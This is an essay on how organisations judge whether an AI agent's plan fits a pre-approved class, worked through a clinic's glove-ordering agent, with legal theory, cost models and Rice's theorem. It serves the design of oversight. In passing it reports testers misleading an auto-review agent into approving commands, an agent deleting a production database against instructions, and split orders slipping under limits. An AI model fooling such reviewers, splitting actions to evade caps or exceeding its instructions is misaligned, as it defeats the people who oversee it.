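# Deciding whether an AI-generated plan falls within a pre-approved class

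## What a pre-approved class of plans is

A pre-approved class is a set of plans that an organisation approves in advance, so that people or machines can carry out any plan in the set without a separate review. A template is the written description of such a class, with its limits and conditions. Organisations used pre-approved classes long before they had AI systems. These classes have become attractive for AI agents (language models connected to tools that let them take actions such as placing orders or editing files) because an agent can produce plans faster than anyone can read them.

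Under a standing order for vaccination, a nurse or pharmacist assesses a patient's immunization status and gives the vaccine according to a protocol that a physician or institution has already approved. The CDC's *Increasing Appropriate Vaccination* explains that the attending physician need not examine the patient or write an order at the time. American rules on trade in nuclear equipment make a similar distinction. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Types of licenses*, a specific licence goes to a named person once the Commission approves an application, while a general licence takes effect without anyone filing one. IT departments have the "standard change", which ServiceNow's guide *Change types* describes as low-risk, fairly common work that follows a set procedure and does not need to go to the advisory board. A user of the Codex coding agent can approve a type of action for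 a whole session (OpenAI, 2026). Payment mandates let a shopper's agent buy within limits that the shopper has signed.

In all of these arrangements, someone or something still has to do a membership check, which means deciding whether the case fits the approved description.

### Who proposes, who judges and who acts

A plan is a description of actions meant to achieve an objective. A language model can write one in a single response, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that carrying it out requires further machinery to pick a step, perform it, observe the result and use that result to choose the next step.

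The proposer is the person or system that produces the plan. A reviewer examines one particular plan and decides whether to approve it. The classifier checks whether the plan belongs to the pre-approved class, and the executor carries the plan out. A classifier can be a machine-learning model, a nurse with a checklist, or a line of code that compares an amount with a limit. One system can hold several of these roles. For example, a purchasing agent that drafts an order, decides it is routine and sends it acts as proposer, classifier and executor.

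The best-known argument for keeping the roles apart comes from Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. A later essay by Drexler set out an alternative, the open agency model. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce many competing plans. Independent critics help compare the plans, and most of the plans are discarded. Task agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, with schedules and budgets, while separate monitors watch the results and guide revisions. In Drexler's later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans choose the plan with advice from AI systems.

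One argument for this design is that a proposal does nothing until someone selects it, so the planner needs no authority to act. Separating planning from acting also makes plans easier to inspect. A single system that does both may hold its plan only as internal computation that nobody can read, whereas a separate planner has to write the plan in a form that the next component can interpret as actions, and a human can often read it too. Drexler adds that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He also expects imperfect alignment techniques to work better in such a structure, because a fault in one component does less damage when others check its output and the tasks have fixed bounds.

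These are roles, though, and Drexler is explicit that one very capable model could fill any or all of them. If the same model writes the plan and criticises it, both outputs may share a blind spot, in which case separating the roles helps little. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Coupled Control, Structured Memory, and Verifiable Action in Agentic AI*, treat the division into proposer, executor and checker as a conjecture, to be judged by whether it produces less correlated error or fewer silent failures than a single system does. Dividing the work also has drawbacks. It opens a communication channel between agents and makes the overall behaviour harder to trace to any one part, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), which identified planner and executor as the most common multi-agent pattern.

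Separation also does not give the judge a standard to apply. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), which borrows from the open agency model, notes that it leaves somewhat ambiguous what an optimal action is. In some settings, the standard comes with the task. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system for improving computer programs in which a coding agent proposes candidates, an isolated evaluator scores them, and a third component keeps the records and sets the context for each new task. None of the three has authority outside its own role. This works because every task comes with an official evaluator. A clinic buying gloves has only a manager's opinions about what it should buy.

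### How a template replaces review

In the open agency model, the reviewer judges each plan in turn. A template lets the reviewer do most of this judging in advance, by approving a description of a class of plans once. The proposer then produces plans, and the classifier compares each one with the description. Plans that fit go straight to the executor, and the reviewer sees only the rest.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give the idea a formal shape under the name "delegation envelope", a pre-authorized region of the space of possible actions. They observe that institutions already delegate in this way, by ratifying rules rather than every individual action. For a set of available actions $A$, the envelope is

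$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) \wedge \epsilon(a) \wedge \pi(a) \wedge \iota(a)\}$$

An action $a$ lies inside the envelope $D$ only if it passes all four tests: it addresses the right task ($\sigma$), rests on admissible evidence ($\epsilon$), uses a permitted method ($\pi$) and falls within the actor's authority ($\iota$). The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks business travel. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, but it must escalate if there is a visa risk. The template doesn't distinguish between these kinds of condition, although a computer can calculate a fare increase and assessing visa risk may require human judgment. Armesto and Kolb offer a conceptual framework and no data, so their definition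 helps in writing a template but doesn't show how accurately anyone can apply it.

Real templates also mix the two sorts of condition. Under the University of California San Diego's *Adult Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Standing Orders* (2021), staff may vaccinate adults aged 18 or over. They must first screen for a history of Guillain-Barré syndrome, moderate or severe acute illness, and severe allergic reactions to eggs or to an earlier dose, and refer patients with "these or other issues" to a physician. Staff can check the age limit from a date of birth alone, but a nurse has to judge what counts as one of the "other issues". The order removes the need for a physician's signature for each patient, an advantage that Immunize.org's guide *Steps to Implementing Standing Orders* advertises, but a trained person still assesses every patient.

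Software agents are usually given pre-approved classes of plans because people who face too many approval prompts get fatigued and start to click "approve" by reflex. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) addresses this with a three-stage gate, in which rules first block some actions outright, other rules then let low-risk actions through, and a human reviews whatever remains. The more actions the rules decide, the less the human has to review. In a user study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants could write standing rules for an agent and chose "ask me" for most of them. Such rules pre-approve nothing, so participants had to make those decisions while the agent was running, and they then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests.

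Pre-approval is also harder to apply to AI-generated plans than to the older examples. According to ServiceNow, a standard change has repeatable steps and a history of success, so checking membership is close to recognising a familiar procedure. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through planners, to systems that largely work out their behaviour at run time. Agents are towards the far end, because a user states a goal and the agent picks the operations as it gathers information. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that two paths to the same goal may touch different resources and have different outside effects, so permission for one path need not cover the other. Whoever wrote the template approved a description without having seen most of the plans that would later be checked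 against it.

### The clinic's gloves

Imagine a clinic whose manager lets an AI purchasing agent "reorder routine supplies from listed vendors, up to $5,000 an order". Those words are the entire template. Over some months the agent produces four plans, all of them using a vendor on the list:

- Plan A: buy $1,200 of the usual nitrile gloves.
- Plan B: buy $9,000 of the usual nitrile gloves, in two orders of $4,500.
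- Plan C: buy $3,000 of latex gloves, because nitrile is out of stock.
- Plan D: plan A again, on the day after a recall notice for the gloves.

Plan A looks like the case the manager had in mind. To pass it, a classifier needs the vendor, the amount, and evidence that the purchase is routine. The order form includes the vendor and the amount, but it doesn't label the purchase "routine" or show that these are the gloves the clinic usually buys.

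In plan B, each order is under $5,000 but the two together are not, so it is unclear whether the plan is within the limit. *Split Purchases*, a US Army rule for staff who hold purchase cards, prohibits intentionally breaking down a known requirement to stay within a limit. Whether a purchase counts as split depends on what the buyer knew. A cardholder who gets a $6,000 request on Monday, places the order, and gets a $5,000 request from the same customer on Wednesday has not split a purchase, because the second request was unknown when the first order went out. If the cardholder had known about the whole $11,000 on Monday, and that total exceeded the limit on a single purchase, the same two orders would have broken the rule. Armesto and Kolb make the more general point that authorization of every step in a sequence is necessary but not sufficient. An institution may let the same person draft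 payment instructions and approve payments, yet forbid them to do both in one workflow. The clinic's template has no clause about sequences, which leaves open whether the classifier should apply one anyway, and whether it could if it sees only one order at a time.

Whether Plan C falls within the class depends on whether buying a substitute counts as a "reorder". Gloves are among the most routine medical supplies, and the clinic needs some. But it has never ordered these gloves before, and some patients and staff are allergic to latex. The manager may not have considered substitutes when writing the template. If so, somebody has to decide whether "reorder routine supplies" covers them, and the template doesn't specify who.

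Plan D has the same item, vendor and amount as plan A, so the order form can't be used to tell them apart. They differ in whether the grounds of approval still hold, meaning the facts and reasons that made the manager willing to approve the class. One of these was presumably that the usual gloves were safe to use. Does a plan still belong to the class if it fits the wording of the class but one of those grounds no longer holds? And if the approval no longer holds, who was responsible for noticing?

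### Good, permitted, or in the class

The membership check determines only whether a plan fits the pre-approved class. It is easy to confuse this with whether the plan is good, meaning that it serves the clinic well at a sensible price, or whether it is permitted, meaning that someone with the authority to allow it has done so and no higher rule forbids it.

Whether a plan falls within the class, whether it is permitted, and whether it is a good idea are separate questions. Another $1,200 order of the usual gloves may fit the template and still waste money if the storeroom is full. A $6,000 vaccine refrigerator may be an excellent purchase that falls outside the class. If the manager signs for it individually, it is permitted but still outside the class. An order can also fit the template without being permitted, if the manager had no authority over that budget.

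Research on agents increasingly separates whether an action is possible or harmless from whether it is authorized. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses 156 short scenarios to test whether models check with a user when they should, and most of the scenarios involve actions that are possible and harmless in themselves. In one pair, the agent proposes the same harmless calendar edit to a user who asked it to move a meeting to 3 PM and to another who asked only for a review of the next day's conflicts. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it is permitted to take, and add that completing a task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority. A good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the plan was correctly judged to fall within the pre-approved class.

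### Two ways to get membership wrong

A false admission occurs when the classifier accepts a plan that does not belong to the class. A false rejection occurs when it refuses a plan that does belong, or sends it to review. Sources that count dangerous actions let through call a false admission a false negative and a false rejection a false positive. Armesto and Kolb call the two errors false autonomy and over-escalation, and Pochampally calls them under-intervention and over-intervention.

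The two error rates can vary independently. Pochampally compared ten models with the majority view of three human annotators. The share of cases in which a model acted although the annotators would have stepped in ranged from 20.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 58.8% for GPT-OSS-20B. The rate of the opposite error ranged only from 19.4% to 29.0%. These figures show roughly how the errors are distributed, but they don't measure how often a clinic's agent would go wrong, because the models were judging permission in general, without a written template, and the annotators were computer-science students who agreed with one another only moderately. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on each kind of case) was between 97.3% and 100%. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from cases that no stated rule settles.

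An organisation can trade false admissions against false rejections. In Armesto and Kolb's probabilistic version of the envelope, the agent acts alone only if the probability that an action passes all four tests reaches a threshold, which never falls as the possible harm rises. The clinic might accept a fairly confident guess for a $40 box of gauze but require near certainty for a $4,500 order. Raising the threshold reduces false admissions but adds false rejections. If it is set high enough, every plan goes to the manager, which is safe but defeats the purpose of having a template.

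The manager is also more likely to notice a false rejection than a false admission. A falsely rejected order goes to the manager, who can see that it was routine and complain about the interruption. A falsely admitted order goes to the vendor, and the manager may learn of the mistake when the invoice comes or when someone opens the box. A clinic that tunes its classifier by counting complaints will therefore count mostly false rejections.

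## The argument that a membership check is itself a review

When the clinic's purchasing agent decides that latex gloves are a routine reorder, it settles something that the manager would otherwise have settled in a review. The manager wrote the template to avoid judging individual orders, but the agent has just judged one. Put generally, the argument has four premises:

1. An approver has grounds for approving a class, and those grounds are what justify carrying out its members without individual review.
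2. A plan gets the benefit of the approval only if a classifier treats it as a member.
3. A criterion that is cheap to apply, such as an amount or a vendor's name, usually tests features that merely accompany the grounds.
4. A criterion that tests the grounds themselves needs the information and judgment of a review.

If all four are true, then for every plan that goes through, either someone or something assesses the grounds during the membership check, someone assessed them earlier while drafting the template, or no one assesses them. Some of the time a template seems to save is therefore spent elsewhere, and some is saved only because the assessment is skipped.

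The clinic's manager trusts the vendors on the list to ship sound goods, so gloves from a listed vendor are normally safe. That no longer holds after the recall in plan D, but a classifier that only compares names will still admit the order. To catch the problem, it would have to check for recall notices, as a careful manager would.

Some designs for AI agents depend heavily on the classification. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risk of each agent action, requires every action with outside effects to go into exactly one of seven classes. Three of the classes are pre-approved by construction, so the software charges nothing for these actions and executes them directly. The sorting uses yes-or-no features, including whether the action commits money, whether it binds an outside party such as a vendor, and whether its effect is "semantically reversible". Someone still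 has to work out the answer for each feature. For example, a clinic manager might ask a lawyer whether an email commits the clinic to a purchase.

*Right-to-Act* (2026), a protocol for deciding whether an AI system's decision may take effect, gives some support to the premise that testing the grounds requires the same information as a review. It calls for each decision to be described in enough detail to evaluate its context, target, scope, timing and consequence. A manager reviewing an order would want much the same information. The protocol also treats its constraints as necessary conditions, so a good score on one can't make up for failing another. It is deliberately abstract, so this support comes from design reasoning and not from measuring how much effort such a check takes.

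### Why the review is hidden

If the manager reviews and signs an order, the clinic has a record of the decision and who made it. Someone who disagrees can ask what standard the manager applied and try to change the manager's mind.

If the agent classes the latex gloves as routine supplies, the purchasing log may contain only the vendor, the amount and the word "approved". The classification has no log entry or named reviewer, and nobody wrote down a standard for "routine". A nurse with a latex allergy who finds the boxes in the storeroom can complain about the gloves, but there is no ruling to appeal. The manager can truthfully reply that the approval covered only routine supplies.

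These problems can be avoided. Under a standing order for vaccination, everyone knows who screens the patients and against what list. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions quickly, recommends that classification records keep the original request, the action derived from it, its links to other actions and the reason for any uncertainty. An auditor could then reconstruct how the system separated one action from another. *ZeroGate* also warns that treating everything an agent does in a task as one approved unit could hide an additional effect. A clinic log containing only "glove restock: approved" might not show that the agent had also signed up for a monthly delivery.

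Judgments made during drafting can be just as hard to find. If the manager never recorded why the limit was $5,000, nobody can later tell whether it was meant to cap a single order or the clinic's total exposure to one mistake. The answer determines whether plan B, with its two $4,500 glove orders, falls within the pre-approved class.

### Kant's regress

The manager could try to remove the need for judgment by making the template more precise, for example by replacing "routine" with "ordered in at least three of the last six months". But if the vendor starts selling the same gloves in boxes of 200 instead of 100, someone has to decide whether this is the same item. Another rule could identify items by product code, but it would stop working if the vendor renumbered its catalogue.

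Immanuel Kant described the general problem in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defined judgment as "the capacity to subsume under rules" (as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*), meaning the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. General logic can't provide instructions for this, because the instructions would be more rules, and applying them would again take judgment. Allison's *Kant's Theory of Taste* (2001) explains that rules for applying rules lead to an infinite regress, so at some level a person must simply be able to see that a case fits.

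Kant thought that people develop this ability through practice, not instruction. A physician or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them, through a lack of natural judgment or of experience with real cases. He thought that examples sharpen judgment, but warned that they seldom match a rule exactly and that people who rely on them start to use rules as formulas. On this view, giving the clinic's classifier fifty sample orders would probably help, but it wouldn't settle how to classify a new order.

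Kant allowed an exception. He restricted the regress to general logic, which disregards what concepts are about, and held that philosophy can specify in advance how the most basic concepts, such as cause and substance, apply to experience. "Routine supplies" isn't such a concept, so the exception doesn't help the clinic.

The regress shows only that rules can't fully govern their own application. It doesn't show that the remaining judgment is difficult, or that someone has to exercise it afresh for every plan. A program that compares $1,200 with $5,000 exercises no judgment when it runs. Someone exercised it earlier, by deciding that the "total" field on the order form is the amount the manager meant and by settling whether that amount includes tax and shipping. Those decisions may cover thousands of orders. Kant's argument therefore supports the claim that judgment comes in somewhere, but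 not the claim that a membership check takes as much work as a review.

### What a template saves

Whether the template is worth having depends on how much effort the membership check takes and how much harm mistakes do. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, study strategies people adopt in advance to avoid or simplify later decisions, such as following a rule or leaving the matter to a friend. They propose, as a rough generalization, that rational people try to minimize the sum of the burden of deciding and the harm from errors.

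Suppose that a review costs $R$ per plan and catches every error. With a template, the organisation pays $c$ to check each plan. The classifier admits a share $a$ of the plans and sends the rest to review. Among the admitted plans, a share $e$ do not belong to the class, and each of these causes a loss $L$. The average cost per plan is then $c + (1-a)R + aeL$. Without the template it would be $R$, so the saving per plan is

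$$R - [c + (1-a)R + aeL] = aR - c - aeL$$

Suppose a review costs $60 and a check costs $1, the classifier admits 95% of plans, and 2 in every 1,000 admitted plans are false admissions. If each false admission costs $5,000, roughly what the clinic would lose by discarding a whole order at the limit, the template saves $57 − $1 − $9.50 = $46.50 per plan. With the other figures unchanged, it loses money once $L$ exceeds about $29,500. The $5,000 limit doesn't rule out a loss of that size, because a patient's severe reaction to latex could cost far more than the gloves.

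The saving also shrinks as the check becomes more like a review. Suppose the clinic's check is so thorough that it costs $60 and lets no errors through. The clinic then loses $3 per plan, because it pays $60 to check every plan and another $60 to review the 5% that the classifier refers to the manager.

A check can cost much more than $1 and still cost much less than $60. The table compares the original check with a more careful one that costs $10 and produces a tenth as many false admissions.

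| Loss from each false admission | Saving per plan with the $1 check | Saving per plan with the $10 check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $54.10 | $46.81 |
| $5,000 | $46.50 | $46.05 |
| $30,000 | −$1.00 | $41.30 |
| $100,000 | −$134.00 | $28.00 |

At $5,000 the two are almost equal. At $30,000 the careful check is clearly better, even though it includes more of a reviewer's work. So it can be sensible to put some review back into the membership check, provided the organisation counts that review as a cost.

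The hardest number to estimate is $e$, because false admissions tend to go unnoticed unless somebody examines admitted orders. To be 95% confident that $e$ is below 2 in 1,000, the clinic would have to review about 1,500 randomly chosen admitted orders and find no mistakes. At $60 each, that costs $90,000, which is more than the template saves on its first 1,900 plans. A small clinic will not do this, so it will have to guess at $e$, even though whether the template saves money overall depends on it.

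Two of the model's simplifications skew the break-even loss in opposite directions. First, real reviewers miss things, as did the participants who approved agent actions that went beyond their own requests. If the manager would catch only half of the errors, only half of the losses are due to using the template, and the break-even loss rises to about $59,000. Second, the model leaves out upkeep. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends sorting actions by reversibility and impact, but notes that the system blocks safe actions if the categories are too coarse, and the classifier becomes a maintenance burden if they are too fine.

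### Doing the analysis once

The model also leaves out the time the manager spends writing the template. If that time costs $2,000 and the clinic saves $46.50 on each order, it recovers the cost after about 43 orders, and every later order benefits from the same work. This is a serious objection to calling the membership check a review, and legal theorists have developed it in detail.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on "excessive" speed is a standard. Rules generally take more work to write and less to apply, so they tend to be worthwhile when the same question comes up often. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit likewise observe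 that people put effort into rules when they expect to make many decisions, or when others need to plan around the outcome.

The objection shows that not every membership check is a review. If the manager has studied six vendors and put them on a list, a classifier that compares a name with the list relies on that study without repeating any of it.

But sometimes the manager didn't do the work. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit sort strategies by how much thinking they require before the decision and how much at the time. They call rules "High-Low" because rules typically take a lot of thinking beforehand and little afterwards. Delegation is "Low-High" because the person who delegates thinks little about the substance and passes the burden to someone else. The vendor list and dollar limit in the clinic's template work like rules, but the word "routine" is closer to a delegation, because the manager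 spent a few seconds on it and left the purchasing agent to work out what it covers. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit recommend rules over delegation when no trustworthy delegate is available, so a manager who doubts the agent's judgment has a particular reason to avoid words like "routine".

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is settled from how detailed the law is, which *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) describes as how finely it distinguishes between kinds of behaviour. The distinction matters here because a drafter can settle a criterion completely in advance and still leave a lot of work for the check. "No product under recall" is a precise rule, but someone has to consult the current recall notices for every order because the drafter can't supply facts that don't exist when the rule is written.

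Recalls also illustrate Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between a rule with exceptions and a presumption. If the template is "reorder gloves, except when they are under recall", an agent that doesn't know whether there is a recall isn't justified in going ahead. If it is "assume that the usual gloves are fine until someone shows otherwise", the agent may proceed without knowing. The two differ only when the agent lacks this information. They then lead to opposite actions in plan D, and the clinic's template doesn't specify which the manager intended. The presumption saves the agent work by leaving somebody else to find out about recalls, so the clinic needs to know who that is.

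Even a well-drafted rule produces errors, because rules usually cover both too much and too little relative to the reasons behind them. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think this is often acceptable, and cite systems such as social security disability and workers' compensation, where there are so many cases that some error is tolerable. They also describe environmental rules that allow a waiver in special circumstances. For a template, though, waivers would mostly correct false rejections, which people already notice and complain about.

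### Checks that are easier than reviews

Someone could also object that checking whether a plan belongs to the class is easier than evaluating it. A reviewer might consider price, need, alternatives and budget, while a membership check might cover only one of these.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a check that takes very little effort. Its Open Agent Trust System sorts the text of an agent's command into one of 33 classes according to the command's consequences, and picks the most severe class if several match. A reassuring description attached to the command doesn't affect the result. When the developers classified 200 commands against two separate ledgers with different histories, every command got the same class both times. This is evidence that the check is consistent, which a reviewer with many orders to get through may well not be, but it doesn't show that the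 classes were right, since a fixed procedure also repeats its mistakes.

A command's class also doesn't show whether the user wanted it. A command that deletes a folder belongs to the same class whether the folder holds scratch files or the clinic's records. Software poses a further obstacle, because no general procedure can determine from a program's code everything it will do.

The premise that testing the grounds takes a review's information and judgment is too strong, because some grounds are easy to test directly. If the manager's only worry about an order is how much money it puts at risk, the amount is itself the ground of approval, and a program can read it. Looking up a recall takes more effort than reading an amount, but much less than a full review. The premise holds best for grounds such as need, purpose or suitability, where the relevant facts are scattered and people have to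 weigh them.

### Mistakes that someone can undo

Another defence of quick checks is that, although they let some bad plans through, the damage can be reversed. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit list small, reversible steps among their strategies for coping with hard decisions, such as living with someone before deciding whether to marry. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) uses this idea to define when an agent's action is licensed. Before the user loses the chance to object, every claim that the action takes for granted must be established by the agent's observations, decided by the user, or disclosed by the agent while the action can still be undone. An agent that cancels a reservation and then mentions that a second one also matched meets this condition if there is still time to reverse the cancellation.

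For the clinic, the agent could order the latex gloves and tell the manager at once that they were a substitute. If the vendor accepts cancellations until the evening, the manager can undo a mistake in a few minutes. This reduces $L$ in the model. Suppose an unnoticed false admission would cost $30,000, but the manager catches 90% of false admissions in time and undoes each for $50. The average loss falls to $3,045. Even if reading the notices costs $5 for each admitted order, the template now saves about $45 per plan instead of losing $1.

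But the manager who reads those notices is still reviewing orders, only more briefly and after the purchase. This may be an excellent arrangement. If the manager doesn't read the notices, the agent still satisfies the definition, even though nobody has reviewed the glove order.

Someone must also decide which actions are reversible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action partly by how hard they are to undo. It rates drafting a memo as fully reversible, merging code as semi-reversible, placing a hold or trading within a cancellation window as partially reversible, and notifying a customer as hard to reverse. A purchase can become harder to reverse even if the order doesn't change. The clinic can cancel the gloves in the afternoon or return them next week, but it can do neither once a nurse has used them on a patient.

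### Executors that cannot leave the class

In some arrangements, nobody needs to classify plans. The clinic could give its agent a prepaid card with $5,000 on it and no other means of payment. The agent can't overspend, so nobody has to check its plans against the limit. A sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, does the same for software. This contradicts the premise that a plan benefits from approval only if a classifier treats it as a member, because every plan the agent can carry out is already in the class.

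How much this achieves depends on whether the boundary addresses the reasons for concern. The prepaid card prevents a $9,000 order unless someone tops it up, but an agent can still spend $3,000 on the wrong gloves, such as latex ones. Limits on single agents can also fail when agents act together. Two agents with a $5,000 card each can carry out plan B between them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that combined actions in multi-agent systems can add capabilities that no single agent has, and so calls for tests of the whole system.

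### The version that survives

Not every membership check is a review. Comparing a name with a carefully prepared list isn't one, and neither is running a program in a well-built sandbox. But a narrower version of the argument holds. If a template's wording leaves it unclear whether a plan belongs to the class, or if the grounds for approval may have changed since someone last checked them, then admitting the plan means either making a judgment that a reviewer would have made or skipping that judgment.

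This claim is something an organisation can act on, because it can go through its grounds of approval and write down who assesses each of them. For the clinic, with a classifier that sees one order at a time, the result might look like this:

| Ground of approval | Who or what assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| The vendor is reliable | The manager, when drawing up the list |
| A mistake puts little money at risk | The classifier, for each order separately; nobody adds up related orders |
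| The clinic needs this item | The purchasing agent, when it decides that the item is "routine" |
| The product is safe to use | The manager, at the time of writing; nobody since |

The agent's decision about need is exactly the kind of hidden review the argument describes, and the clinic could make it visible by recording the agent's reasons and letting staff challenge them. A record wouldn't help with the recalled gloves, because nobody is assessing their safety, so there would be nothing to record. The clinic would first have to give someone the job of watching for recalls.

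## Membership by form: lists, patterns and limits

A program can check without help whether the vendor is on the list and whether the order is over $5,000. These two conditions in the clinic's template are formal criteria, meaning they test the visible form of a plan, such as a name, an amount or the first word of a command. "Routine" is a semantic criterion because it concerns what the purchase is and what it is for.

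Formal criteria are quick to apply and give the same answer every time. Anyone who can read the list can predict whether an order will pass, and can point to the line that stopped it. A $6,000 order exceeds a $5,000 limit even if an agent argues persuasively that the order is routine. A model that judges requests is easier to persuade. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies risky actions by OpenAI's Codex, and reports that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands.

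Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, separates how precise a policy is from how firmly a mechanism enforces it. A list of forbidden words is precise, and a program can enforce it with certainty. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy, so it needs a trained model that will sometimes be wrong. Baracaldo accepts both but objects to putting a precise rule in a language model's prompt and relying on the model to follow it. One agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. On this advice, the clinic should put its $5,000 limit in the payment software, or in the scopes and policy engines that control access to it, and not only in the agent's prompt. The limit would then be enforced reliably, though it could still be badly chosen.

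### Rules that cover too much and too little

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) summarizes an account of this problem from the book *Playing by the Rules*. A rule is a generalization with a justification behind it, and the two rarely match exactly. A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some 15-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" is over-inclusive when it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive when it lets in a bear. A template grants permission, so the consequences are reversed. An over-inclusive template lets through plans that the grounds of approval don't support, while an under-inclusive one makes the manager review plans that those grounds do support.

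Schauer also asks whether the person applying a rule may consider its purpose. Someone who treats "No dogs allowed" as a rule of thumb will let a guide dog in. If the rule is "entrenched", its wording counts as a reason to keep the dog out, even though doing so defeats the rule's purpose.

This helps with plan D, the order for recalled gloves that fits the wording of the template. If the formal limits are entrenched and fully define the class, plan D belongs to it, and the mistake is in the template. If the limits are rules of thumb, plan D falls outside the class, but the classifier can detect this only by examining the grounds for the limits. A program that compares names and numbers always treats the limits as entrenched. It can therefore be 100% accurate about membership and still admit orders that the manager would have refused.

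A classifier could instead use the purpose behind the wording only to narrow the class, or only to broaden it. Schauer observes that narrowing the restaurant's rule to admit the guide dog seems to assert less authority than broadening it to exclude pigs, though this depends on which official mistakes one fears more. In the clinic, a classifier that narrows the template sends an odd order to the manager for review, while one that broadens it lets the clinic spend money on something the manager never approved.

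### The clinic adds a spending cap

The clinic needs a substitute for "routine" before it can apply formal tests to all four plans. Suppose it accepts any product code it has ordered in the past six months, and keeps the vendor list and the $5,000 limit per order.

| Plan | Result of the formal tests | What the manager would want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: usual gloves, $1,200 | Admitted | Admitted |
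| B: usual gloves, two orders of $4,500 | Both admitted | A review, if the limit was meant to cap the whole purchase |
| C: latex gloves, $3,000 | Sent to the manager, because the code is new | A review |
| D: recalled gloves, $1,200 | Admitted | Stopped |

The code test correctly stops plan C, but it is crude and would also stop a harmless switch from blue nitrile gloves to purple ones.

According to DeCew's review of *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer doesn't regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective. When a counterexample turns up, someone has to decide whether to keep the rule or revise it. Suppose the manager sees plan B and adds a cap of $8,000 in any 30 days. If the clinic has bought nothing else that month, the first glove order passes, but the second would bring the total to $9,000 and so goes to the manager, which removes a false admission. But in flu season, when the clinic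 has already spent $7,000 on routine supplies, the cap also stops plan A, which the manager would have readily signed.

The cap only adds up amounts, so unlike the Army's rule on split purchases it can't tell a divided purchase from two unrelated ones.

Choosing a better cap can help if the clinic's other routine spending doesn't vary too much. Let $s$ be that spending over the past 30 days and $K$ the cap. Admitting plan A requires $s + 1{,}200 \le K$, and stopping the second half of plan B requires $s + 9{,}000 > K$. If $s$ stays between $1,000 and $7,000, a cap of $9,000 does both. If $s$ ranges from $1,000 to $10,000, no fixed cap does both, because admitting plan A when spending is highest requires a cap of at least $11,200, and stopping plan B when spending is lowest requires one below $10,000. The manager could set a higher cap for flu season, but that would add another rule to maintain.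 No spending cap can single out plan D, because recalled gloves cost the same as safe ones.

### Plans written as programs

Plans A to D are short lists of purchases, but an agent may write its plan as a program, such as a script that checks the storeroom every night and orders whatever is low. The classifier may then have to judge from the code whether the script will ever exceed the cap.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can, for every possible program, finish and correctly answer whether the program has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of such a property.

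A program can make its behaviour depend on a question that nobody knows how to answer. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture is unproven, and certifying the program as safe would amount to a proof. The same method works with any computation. If a program performs the forbidden action only after the computation ends, it is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. A checker that classified every program correctly could therefore predict whether any computation will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

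A test that always finishes can therefore only approximate a semantic property of programs, because a test that passed exactly the programs with the property would be the procedure that Rice ruled out. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version of this for models that can output any text. If no algorithm can decide which outputs a policy forbids, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a filter that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

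The designer can still choose which kind of error to allow. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested a much cruder rule, which admits a program only if it contains no forbidden instruction. Among tiny model programs, the rule admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. An exact method exists for models this small, so the rule rejected the other safe programs because it is crude, not because of Rice's theorem.

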